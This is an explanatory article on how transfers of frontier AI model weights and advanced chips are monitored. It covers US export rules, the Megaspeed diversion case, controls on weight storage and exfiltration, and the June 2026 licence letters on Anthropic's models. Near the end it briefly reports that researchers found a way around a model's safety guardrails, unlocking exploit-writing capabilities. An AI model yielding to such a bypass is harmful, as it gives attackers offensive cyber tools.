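# Independent monitoring of transfers of frontier AI model weights and computing power

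## What counts as a transfer, and what a monitor does

Independent monitoring of AI transfers means that a person or body outside the deal checks where the most capable AI models, and the chips that train and run them, go. It borrows from export control, in which a government decides what may leave its territory, and from arms control, in which states admit inspectors to test one another's declarations. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about who should do the monitoring and what powers the monitor needs. Part of the difficulty is defining "transfer", because a company can gain the use of a thousand chips in another country without anyone moving them.

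### Weights, accelerators and training compute

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's input. To train the model, a developer runs the program on large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. The developer then stores the weights as files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, describes "frontier" models in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

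The hardware consists mostly of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. These calculations are mainly multiplications of matrices and vectors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, and a chip with many small cores working in parallel does them far more efficiently than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 and H200, released in 2022 and 2024, are the usual examples. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. The Board estimates that training compute for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

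Someone who obtains the weights of a finished model avoids the cost of training it but still needs accelerators to run it. Accelerators can also be used to train new models or to run more copies of a model the holder already has. Without existing weights, however, producing a frontier model takes months of work by people who know how to train one.

Chips are easier to monitor than weights because chips are physical objects and weights are information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for monitoring computing power because it is physical, countable and concentrated in large data centres, and because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, and anyone can copy them easily. The same is true of weights once they exist as files.

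### The kinds of transfer

From here on, a transfer is any act that puts weights or accelerators in the possession of a new party or in a new place, or makes computing power available to a new party or in a new place. Eight kinds of transfer matter for monitoring.

| Transfer | Does anything physical move? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment of chips abroad | Yes | Yes, if the holder returns them or a state seizes them |
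| Resale of chips within a country | Usually, though the buyer may leave them in place | Yes, on the same terms |
| Rental by remote access | No | The provider can cut off the customer, who keeps the results |
| Copying weights to another site or company | No, unless someone carries a disk | Not with certainty, since another copy may survive |
| Access to a model without its weights | No | The provider can close the account; the user keeps the answers |
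| Change of ownership | No | A later sale can restore control, but not secrecy |
| Open release of weights | No | No |
| Theft | Only if the thief takes chips or disks | Police can recover chips, but not every copy of a file |

US export law divides the movement of hardware into exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A resale within a country may produce no customs record, which is one reason a chip's first delivery address is poor evidence of where it is now. For example, US authorities suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, The Korea Times reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers or chips routed through Malaysia went on to undeclared destinations.

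Megaspeed also rents Chinese companies remote access to chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically for rent, without receiving the chips, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on chips and software, used to advise that such a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. It changed its position in November 2026 with a rule on large rentals to companies from China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

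A chip can now become subject to a new licence requirement without being moved. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts using already installed chips for restricted customers above the rule's threshold. A provider can end remote access instantly, but a customer who has trained a model on the rented chips can download the weights before the contract ends. Ending access does not reverse that transfer of weights.

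A sender that transfers weights keeps its own copy. The transfer time depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. The recipient may be another company or the same developer's data centre in a different country, with different guards and under different law. Even if a recipient deletes its copy in front of witnesses, they cannot rule out that it made another copy earlier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore consider one arrangement promising for agreements that depend on watching every running copy of a model. Strong security would keep the weights inside one data centre, and the monitor would watch that data centre closely.

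Access to a model without its weights is the borderline case. The user sends questions through a website or a programming interface, and the developer runs the model on its own machines and returns only the answers. The user gains some use of computing power but cannot copy the model, remove its safeguards or run it after the developer withdraws the service. The developer still gives something away, because the answers can be used to train another model.

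A change of ownership is easy to overlook because no files or chips move, but it matters under US rules. The November 2026 rule covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in a restricted country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A takeover could therefore make a data centre's customer restricted even if its staff and programs stay the same.

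Weights cannot be recalled once they have been openly released or stolen. After an open release, a monitor can track only who has the hardware to run the model. When BIS first introduced a control on weights, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it limited the control to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Theft is a harder problem because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. No system of declarations can cover theft directly, since the only party who knows of the transfer has every reason to keep quiet.

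### Total processing performance

US rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply–accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In other words, TPP is operations per second, in trillions, times bit length. Most accelerators can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting value is the one that counts. Some chips also have a faster mode for matrices in which many entries are zero, but the measure leaves that extra speed out.

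*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the US think tank IFP, lists both the H100 and the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives each chip a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the United States began to restrict single chips in 2022. The rule of November 2026 applies to rentals above 12 million TPP in total, which is about 758 of either chip. This is close to the 750 or so that TechCrunch published and that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. It would take more than 5,000 H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits, to reach the same total.

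The measure has weaknesses as a basis for setting thresholds. It counts a 4-bit operation as exactly half an 8-bit operation, even when the work can't use 4-bit numbers. Each accelerator in Nvidia's newer GB300 systems can perform 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits but only 5,000 trillion at 8 bits, according to IFP. Its TPP is calculated from the 4-bit figure and comes to 60,000, so 200 of these accelerators reach 12 million. If a developer trains at 8 bits, those 200 accelerators deliver about a third less computing than 758 H100s with the same total TPP. IFP reported at the end of 2025 that companies were not yet using the full 4-bit speed for training.

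TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it moves data to and from its memory about 40% faster, and Nvidia claims it runs language models up to twice as fast. And TPP is a rate, whereas training compute is the total number of operations. At their theoretical peak, 758 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Half as many could do the same in 180 days, so a monitor needs to know how long a customer is renting chips, as well as how many, to judge how large a model the customer can train.

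### Notification, verification and inspection

Suppose a company in Singapore moves 1,000 H200s to a data centre in Malaysia. If it has a duty of notification, it tells the monitor, before or after the move, the number of chips, their serial numbers and the destination address. The monitor then knows only what the company claims about the move.

Verification means checking the claim against evidence that the company does not fully control. The monitor could compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and the dates with the carrier's papers. It could also ask the electricity supplier how much power the data centre draws. IFP estimates that a server with eight H200s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips at full load need about 1.3 megawatts. A reading far below that would give the monitor a reason to ask whether the chips are elsewhere, though they might just be idle.

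In an inspection, the monitor's staff enter the building, open the racks, count the chips, read the serial numbers and question the people who work there. The on-site checks at Megaspeed by Commerce Department agents and Singapore police, which The Korea Times mentions along with an interview of the businesswoman Alice Huang, were inspections. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors do the same and then leave security cameras behind, because a count shows only what was there on the day of the visit. They use "verification" for any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following the rules, including inspections. A narrower sense that excludes inspections is more useful here, because a government may accept checks on its paperwork long before it lets foreigners into a data centre.

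The difference between notification and verification is where the evidence comes from. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A power figure that a data centre reports from its own meter is notification, but it would count as verification if the electricity company supplied it.

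An inspector who can count chips may also learn what they are being used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the parties agree in advance on limits that protect secrets but still allow the inspector to answer the question at issue. For instance, an inspector sent to count accelerators might be allowed to open every rack but not to look at any screens.

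### Four tests of neutrality

A competent and honest monitor can still belong to one side. A monitor is neutral if neither the sender, the recipient nor the government of either can appoint, pay or dismiss it alone, and if both the sender and the recipient receive its findings.

The Commerce Department agents at Megaspeed fail all four tests, since they work for the US government and report to it. Failing the tests doesn't mean they did poor work. They were state-appointed monitors. A monitor is state-appointed if a government chooses or approves it and receives its findings, even if a company pays for it. A company-appointed monitor gets its access and mandate from a contract with the company it checks, so the company can usually end the arrangement by letting the contract lapse.

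An inspector can pass some of the four tests and fail others. Two governments might jointly choose an inspector and share the cost, yet leave one of them free to expel the inspector at a day's notice. Or the inspector might be protected from dismissal but have to send every finding first to the exporting state, which could then withhold any it disliked. An inspector would pass all four tests only if the two governments agreed on the appointment, paid into a common fund, needed a joint decision to dismiss the inspector and received the report on the same day.

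### Who should do the watching

The US government holds that the exporting state should control transfers itself, through licences and its own agents. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading US developers, have pledged to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access comparable to an employee's) under arrangements the companies make themselves. The most developed proposals for a monitor that both ends of a transfer could trust come from Scher and Thiergart and from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Scher and Thiergart describe inspections under agreements between states. The Board suggests that developers notify their government or an international body before large training runs, and that rival states build neutral data centres together. The Board concedes, however, that states may find inspection too intrusive and that a third party trusted by all is hard to find. Scher and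 Thiergart accept that the United States may not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security around weights preserve its lead.

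## Government control of chips and computing power

The exporting state is the only proposed monitor that already oversees chip transfers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses sales of advanced accelerators, asks sellers for their records, sends agents to check on buyers abroad and works with prosecutors on suspected smuggling. Its authority extends to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but under a "foreign direct product rule" US export law also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The National Law Review notes that a covered chip remains subject to that law even when built into a foreign-made board or server.

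### The case for the exporting state

The argument for leaving monitoring to the exporting government rests mostly on powers that no one else has. A buyer that wants Nvidia's chips has to accept American conditions, whether or not its own government has signed an agreement. An international monitor would have to negotiate for each power that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets from statute.

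Governments also have sources of information that no private auditor has. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed after its own monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* recounts a later CNN report that intelligence intercepts about ties between a Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive had prompted a classified memo to senior officials. An outside monitor would see material like that only if a government chose to share it.

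The US government can also punish foreign companies, and one of its main tools is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that a foreign company can be listed for acting against US security interests, even if it has broken no rule. For a data centre operator that plans to buy newer chips, being listed may be worse than a fine. The November 2026 rule on remote access extends the threat to whole countries. Its Federal Register text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

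All this depends on the government wanting to use its powers. It also wants to protect the US chip industry and manage relations with China, and its policy on chip exports to China has changed direction more than once since 2024.

### From licence to penalty

Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a Malaysian company's data centre. Since 19 November 2026, the distributor has had to apply to BIS for a licence before the chips move. BIS considers the effect on US national security, the quality of Malaysia's export controls and how well Malaysia works with BIS on enforcement.

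Whether BIS grants an export licence depends heavily on the destination and on who owns the buyer. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes that it will refuse most sales to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, though it reviews some lower-performance chips for China case by case. It presumes approval for several other groups of countries. A Chinese company cannot get easier treatment by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore, because a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers such subsidiaries wherever they operate. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026 (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

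Sellers do much of the checking themselves. Under US export law, a seller may not go ahead with a sale if it has "knowledge" of a violation, which includes awareness of a high probability of one. The 2025 policy statement also forbids exporters to "self-blind", or avoid finding out. In practice, a distributor selling to a data centre has to ask who owns it and what it will do with the chips, and keep the answers.

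BIS can then ask for those records. It can also ask the supplier directly, including about indirect sales through resellers. Legal 500 points out that a company's purchases may come under review before the government has contacted the company. This method works well for finding out what a company bought, but the supplier may never learn of it if the buyer later transfers the chips to someone else.

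After goods are exported, BIS carries out end-use checks, in which its agents visit the buyer, look for the goods and ask how the buyer is using them. The agents have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation. Host governments have a reason to cooperate because, under the licence policy, a country that turns agents away can expect its companies' licence applications to fare worse.

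If the evidence is strong enough, BIS can fine the company or restrict its access to US goods, and the Justice Department can prosecute. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report*, the two departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration. The departments published these figures themselves, while critics were attacking their handling of Megaspeed. Charges are also weak evidence of how much smuggling goes undetected.

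### H200-class sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. According to the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China. The seller must also show that the exports will not use up factory capacity needed for American orders. BIS can use sales figures to check compliance with the cap, without access to anything in China.

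The conditions on use are harder to enforce. The applicant has to disclose the customer and the people who will use the chips remotely. The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. So the recipient polices the use of the chips it receives, and American agents can't enter a building in China without the Chinese government's consent.

An independent laboratory must also test each shipment in the United States before export. This counts as verification in the sense used here because the tester is not the seller and the chips are still within reach of American law. The laboratory can confirm that a chip performs as the licence says, but not who will use it later in China.

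BIS may have had little chance to learn whether the conditions work. Eastland reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors not to expect revenue from the country (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

### Data Center Validated End User

For two years the United States had a scheme that came closer to standing inspection rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which took effect in October 2024. *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that after a foreign data centre passed one demanding review, American suppliers could ship approved chips to it without a separate licence for every order.

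In return, the operator had to consent to on-site checks by US officials. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS could also ask for detailed information about the operator's customers, security and compliance procedures, and that the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

An operator that consents to inspections in advance does so before anyone has a reason to hide anything, and a later refusal is a warning sign. Without that consent, an agency that suspects diversion has to arrange access while the company has time to move the chips. The inspectors would still have been American officials reporting to Washington. Neither the operator nor its government could have used their findings to show a sceptical third country that the chips were in place, unless BIS agreed to publish them.

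The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme along with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which BIS had never enforced. An older, general Validated End User programme remains in place. BIS can also attach conditions to individual licences, but the new duties in the November rule are mainly customer checks, filings and reports.

### The remote-access rule

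After 2023 Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent them. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers partly because data centres there rented computing power to China. The article interprets the November rule as a response to that trade. In May 2025 BIS had warned that supplying chips to such a data centre could require a licence, but only if the supplier knew that the resulting model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers rarely know what a model will be used for. The November rule depends instead on how much computing power the customer gets and where its parent company has its headquarters, which are both easier to check.

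Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to restricted customers. Restricted customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to exceed the limit, as are five of the large racks in which Nvidia sells a similar chip. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice this limit in a year without a licence.

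The count covers all restricted customers at one data centre and at any "linked" centres that share resources and workloads as a unit. A centre with 2,000 H100s could rent 700 of them (11.1 million TPP) to Chinese companies and stay below the limit. If it shared its workloads with a second site that rented out another 100, the total would reach 12.7 million and exceed the limit. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of two unconnected providers might stay outside the rule, unless it used them in a way that made the two sites work as one.

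To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, a chip seller must now obtain the checks that a data centre runs on its own customers and be able to give them to BIS. Those checks must cover indirect ownership and control. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

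This gives BIS information about foreign data centres without site visits, but the data centres supply that information themselves. A seller can compare it with company registers but cannot see which customer is running what on the machines.

**Duties after delivery.** Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a sale needs no licence, the seller must tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one. BIS treats such a change as a transfer, and the operator must apply for the licence. WilmerHale observes that this applies even to an operator that was not involved in importing the chips, and that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

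Data centres that were already serving restricted customers at this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, an operator that keeps serving these customers without one will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift or define the "significant" computing power that triggers the licence requirement, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

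BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal under an older control. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says that this includes cases in which the Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. For example, if a centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company, the rental amounts to 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold, but on BIS's reading whoever exported the chips for that customer needed a licence. In the rule's preamble, BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable", and BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power fell outside its rules gives grounds to contest them.

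BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it. A court challenge could therefore remove some of the controls that the exporting state relies on.

Even if the rule stands, it has two gaps. It doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, so a Chinese company can rent from one without triggering section 744.24. It also exempts data centres that give restricted customers computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided that someone files a report with BIS. The same accelerators can train a language model, so to check the exemption BIS would need to know what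 the chips are computing, which a customer list does not show.

### Different terms for different countries

The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need these licences if the supplier files monthly reports under section 743.10. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the type of chip, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

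That is useful for spotting unusual orders, but the required details, as listed by the National Law Review, don't include serial numbers. An inspector could use a report to check whether a warehouse held the right number of H200s, but not whether they were the ones reported.

The Gulf states get easier terms. Exports to the United Arab Emirates require a licence, but Holland & Knight says that transactions involving only certain preapproved companies are exempt. Where a licence is still necessary, BIS presumes approval. A&O Shearman connects this to a separate July 2026 rule, "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Preapproval moves scrutiny to the start, so it matters a great deal whether anyone checks on the approved companies afterwards. The Emirates may get easier terms than Malaysia because the risk of diversion is lower there, but the terms may also reflect the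 value the US government places on the Emirates as a partner. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the evidence behind the approvals.

### The Megaspeed case

The Megaspeed case is the best public test of these powers so far, because BIS used most of them on that one company. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of the case. The Department of Justice (2026) said it does not usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate information.

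Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

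Some of this worked. The Commerce Department noticed a suspicious buyer, Megaspeed, obtained its supplier's records and got into Megaspeed's premises with the host government's help. Nvidia, the supplier, stopped supplying Megaspeed within weeks of the records request, although the departments don't say why. A monitor without legal powers would have struggled to do as much.

Accounts of the joint statement don't include a count of the chips the check found or a comparison with Nvidia's sales records. Legal 500 notes that the statement doesn't identify the items involved or the rules that Megaspeed may have broken, and it announces no charges. The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China therefore remains an allegation 17 months after American agents visited.

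The inspection may also have been in the wrong place. Singaporean officials took part, which suggests that it happened in Singapore. Counting equipment there would not show whether servers sent to Malaysia were later moved elsewhere. Even a complete count in Malaysia would not have shown whether Chinese companies were using the chips remotely. In June 2025 it was far from clear that US rules prohibited such remote use.

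The most serious criticism is that the government was slow to act on the information it had. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated security warnings, MeriTalk reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said Commerce had been late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times. If that is right, the monitoring system detected a problem and the government delayed acting on it for diplomatic reasons. The joint statement, however, credits Lutnick's department with excellent work.

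There are also allegations of private interest. The New York Times, as Hindustan Times summarises it, reported that Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales. It also reported that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data centre meant to serve a Chinese technology company. Nvidia's records were central to the inquiry. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his personal ties to Alice Huang and returned 11 days later. US officials have disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence recruited her, and Beijing calls the espionage claims unfounded. None of this shows that Nvidia's records were wrong, but it makes it harder for outsiders to accept them without verification.

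### What Congress may add

Members of Congress have responded by trying to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill. By November, the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House version had no comparable provisions. In December, Eastland reported that the leaders negotiating the final text had agreed to include all three bills with few changes. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have done every year for half a century.

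The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In December Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. As Eastland describes it, the Act covers devices and inventories and gives American inspectors no new right to enter a foreign data centre. Inspectors would know better where to look, but would still need permission from the host government or the operator to enter.

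The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Under the version introduced in the House, Commerce would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January.

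The notice would let people outside the executive branch object before the chips leave. Americans who worry that Commerce is too soft on China would have a real check on it, but a Malaysian or Chinese official would see another American institution with much the same interests as Commerce.

### Who learns of a transfer

Under the current rules, information about transfers flows to BIS or stays with the companies.

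| Event | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sale that needs a licence | BIS, from the application | Before shipment |
| Sale to an American-owned company in one of the five countries | BIS, from the monthly report | The following month |
| Sale to a foreign data centre that needs no licence | The seller, which keeps the customer checks | BIS learns if it asks |
| Data centre starts serving restricted customers above 12 million TPP | BIS, if the operator applies for a licence | Before the change |
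| Rental below the threshold | The provider and its customer | No notice to BIS under section 744.24 |

None of the duties in the table requires anyone to notify the host government, though it may have customs records and BIS may ask for its help with a check. The public learns even less, because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the rules, generally keeps licence applications confidential. Companies have a fair claim to that secrecy, since an application can reveal prices, customers and plans. But it also means that outsiders can seldom test a BIS decision until a prosecutor brings charges and presents the evidence in court.

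The disclosure duty for data centres that The Vanguard USA reported may soon give Malaysia its own figures on chip imports. Malaysian officials could compare these with the figures BIS receives from sellers, and any mismatch would help both governments decide where to send inspectors. But BIS would have to agree to share its reports, which the November rule, as the law firms describe it, doesn't require.

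## Government control of model weights

Two governments have tried to extend export controls from chips to model weights. In the United States, BIS issued a rule on weights in January 2025, never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026. Between those dates, the Commerce Department used a private letter to restrict two Anthropic models. China published draft controls on 16 October 2026 and has required exporters to register since that day.

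### What carries over from chips to files

In its 2025 rule, BIS said it wanted to control weights because a rival may find it much harder to train new weights than to work out a model's architecture and supporting code, which are often public anyway. BIS also argued that sending a model to any foreign country adds some risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It did not require all weights to stay in the United States, because American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

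Part of the case for leaving chip transfers to the exporting state also applies to model weights. Only a few companies hold the weights of the leading closed models, and a government with jurisdiction over those companies can order them to stop a transfer and punish them if they refuse. Its intelligence services may also learn of a theft before the company does.

Transfers of weights leave far fewer records than sales of chips, though. BIS could ask Nvidia what it had sold to Megaspeed, but when a developer copies weights to its own servers in another country, there is no supplier to ask and no customs entry. The developer may hold the only record. On-site checks are also less useful for weights. Agents can compare a count of 1,000 chips with invoices, but finding a copy of the weights where it should be tells them nothing about other copies.

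BIS also has less leverage over a recipient of weights than over a recipient of chips. A data centre that misuses its chips risks losing access to the next generation, but a company with a complete set of weights can keep running them whatever BIS decides later. The company may still want the successor model, which would leave BIS some leverage.

### ECCN 4E091

BIS created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, an entry on the US list of controlled goods, software and technology, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. About 6,500 H100s running at their theoretical peak for 90 days would reach that total, and a real training run would need more because chips seldom run that fast. In January 2025,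 BIS believed no model had yet crossed the threshold but expected some to do so soon.

BIS exempted published weights, however much computing power had gone into training them. The rule, whose text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt.

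The exemption makes sense because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a model that is as good. But it also let any developer in the world, including a Chinese one, raise BIS's threshold by publishing a stronger model.

A third exemption covered closed models built on published weights, as long as the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. Developers could work out for themselves whether a model was covered or ask BIS to confirm it.

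The rule required a licence to send a covered model's weights to any destination. BIS would presume refusal if the user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad in facilities equipped with controlled US chips. The control still applied to weights that had been fine-tuned or compressed.

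**Storage abroad.** Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could keep covered weights abroad without a licence, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, if the facility met three sets of security conditions:

- The building had to meet demanding US government standards for computer security. It could have no windows in the server area, and it needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
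- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to decide how much data each connection to them needed to send out, and then monitor and cap the rate. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.
- The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insider threats. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country were to be excluded.

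Someone could extract a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slow even for a home internet connection. The six-month test would therefore have put almost any ordinary link to the servers under the stricter condition.

An outside assessor accredited by a US government office had to certify the building's security every year, and the certificate had to be available to BIS. This was a form of verification, since the operator could not certify itself. However, the reporting duties attached to this licence exception concerned chips. AGORA's text has no matching duty to report each copy of the weights, so BIS could have learned that a data centre in Malaysia was secure without learning whose weights it held.

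BIS also wanted cloud companies to provide warning. If a customer from outside the United States and the 18 partners trained a model of this size on rented chips, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights were never enforced. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that Commerce could revive the control on weights without notice or a comment period. The November 2026 rule on remote access ended that possibility by deleting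 both ECCN 4E091 and the related foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

While ECCN 4E091 was unused, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models by other means. Anthropic had strictly limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, warning that it was good at finding computer vulnerabilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for developers to submit their most advanced models for government review. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

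Within days, a US company called senior officials to say that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* tentatively identifies the caller as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. A Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cites public reports that the method gave users unrestricted cybersecurity capabilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them.

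At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce issued an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that particular exports now need a licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. This included making them available to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

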